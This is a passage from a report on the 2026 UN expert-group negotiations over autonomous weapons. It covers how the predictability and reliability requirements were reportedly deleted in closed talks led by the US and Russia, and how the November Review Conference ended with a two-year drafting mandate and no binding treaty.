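The United States objected on legal grounds, arguing that the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon and that the paragraph had to be tied to existing rules on attacks. It was willing to keep part of the idea and proposed tests "to assess the reliability" of a weapon, including how it identifies and engages targets. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security accepted that predictability is not a separate legal requirement, but argued that the existing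 rules depend on it because nobody can weigh civilian harm they can't foresee. They suggested spreading the paragraph's substance across others, with states keeping operational logs so that investigators could reconstruct what a weapon did.

The Chair kept the paragraph on 3 September and added an explanation of the disputed terms, but it was reportedly dropped in the final negotiations. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" systems removed during about 15 hours of closed-door talks, along with a duty to consider ethics and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI. The Post cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, so their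 public statements two days earlier are the best guide to their reasons.

Other evidence fits this account, though none of it directly confirms which words the group removed. On the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, citing two diplomatic sources, that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. When the Chair summarised the adopted report, he said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but he did not mention predictability or reliability.

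If the Chair's summary is accurate, some of the substance remains, because people can hardly understand a weapon's anticipated effects if they can't predict them at all. But a state could claim to understand in general terms how its munition learns without showing how often the munition will mistake a weather radar for a target. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

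### The November Review Conference

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the convention's parties to endorse its elements at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that the parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Once the group has drafted it, the parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol to the convention or a voluntary framework. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise describes a compromise under which the rules could be legally binding or optional.

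The United States had favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

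The group can therefore reopen the threshold for changing mission parameters, the duty to review modifications and predictability. It still works by consensus, so a majority can't settle any of these issues if the United States or Russia objects. Any binding protocol it produces will apply only to the states that join it.
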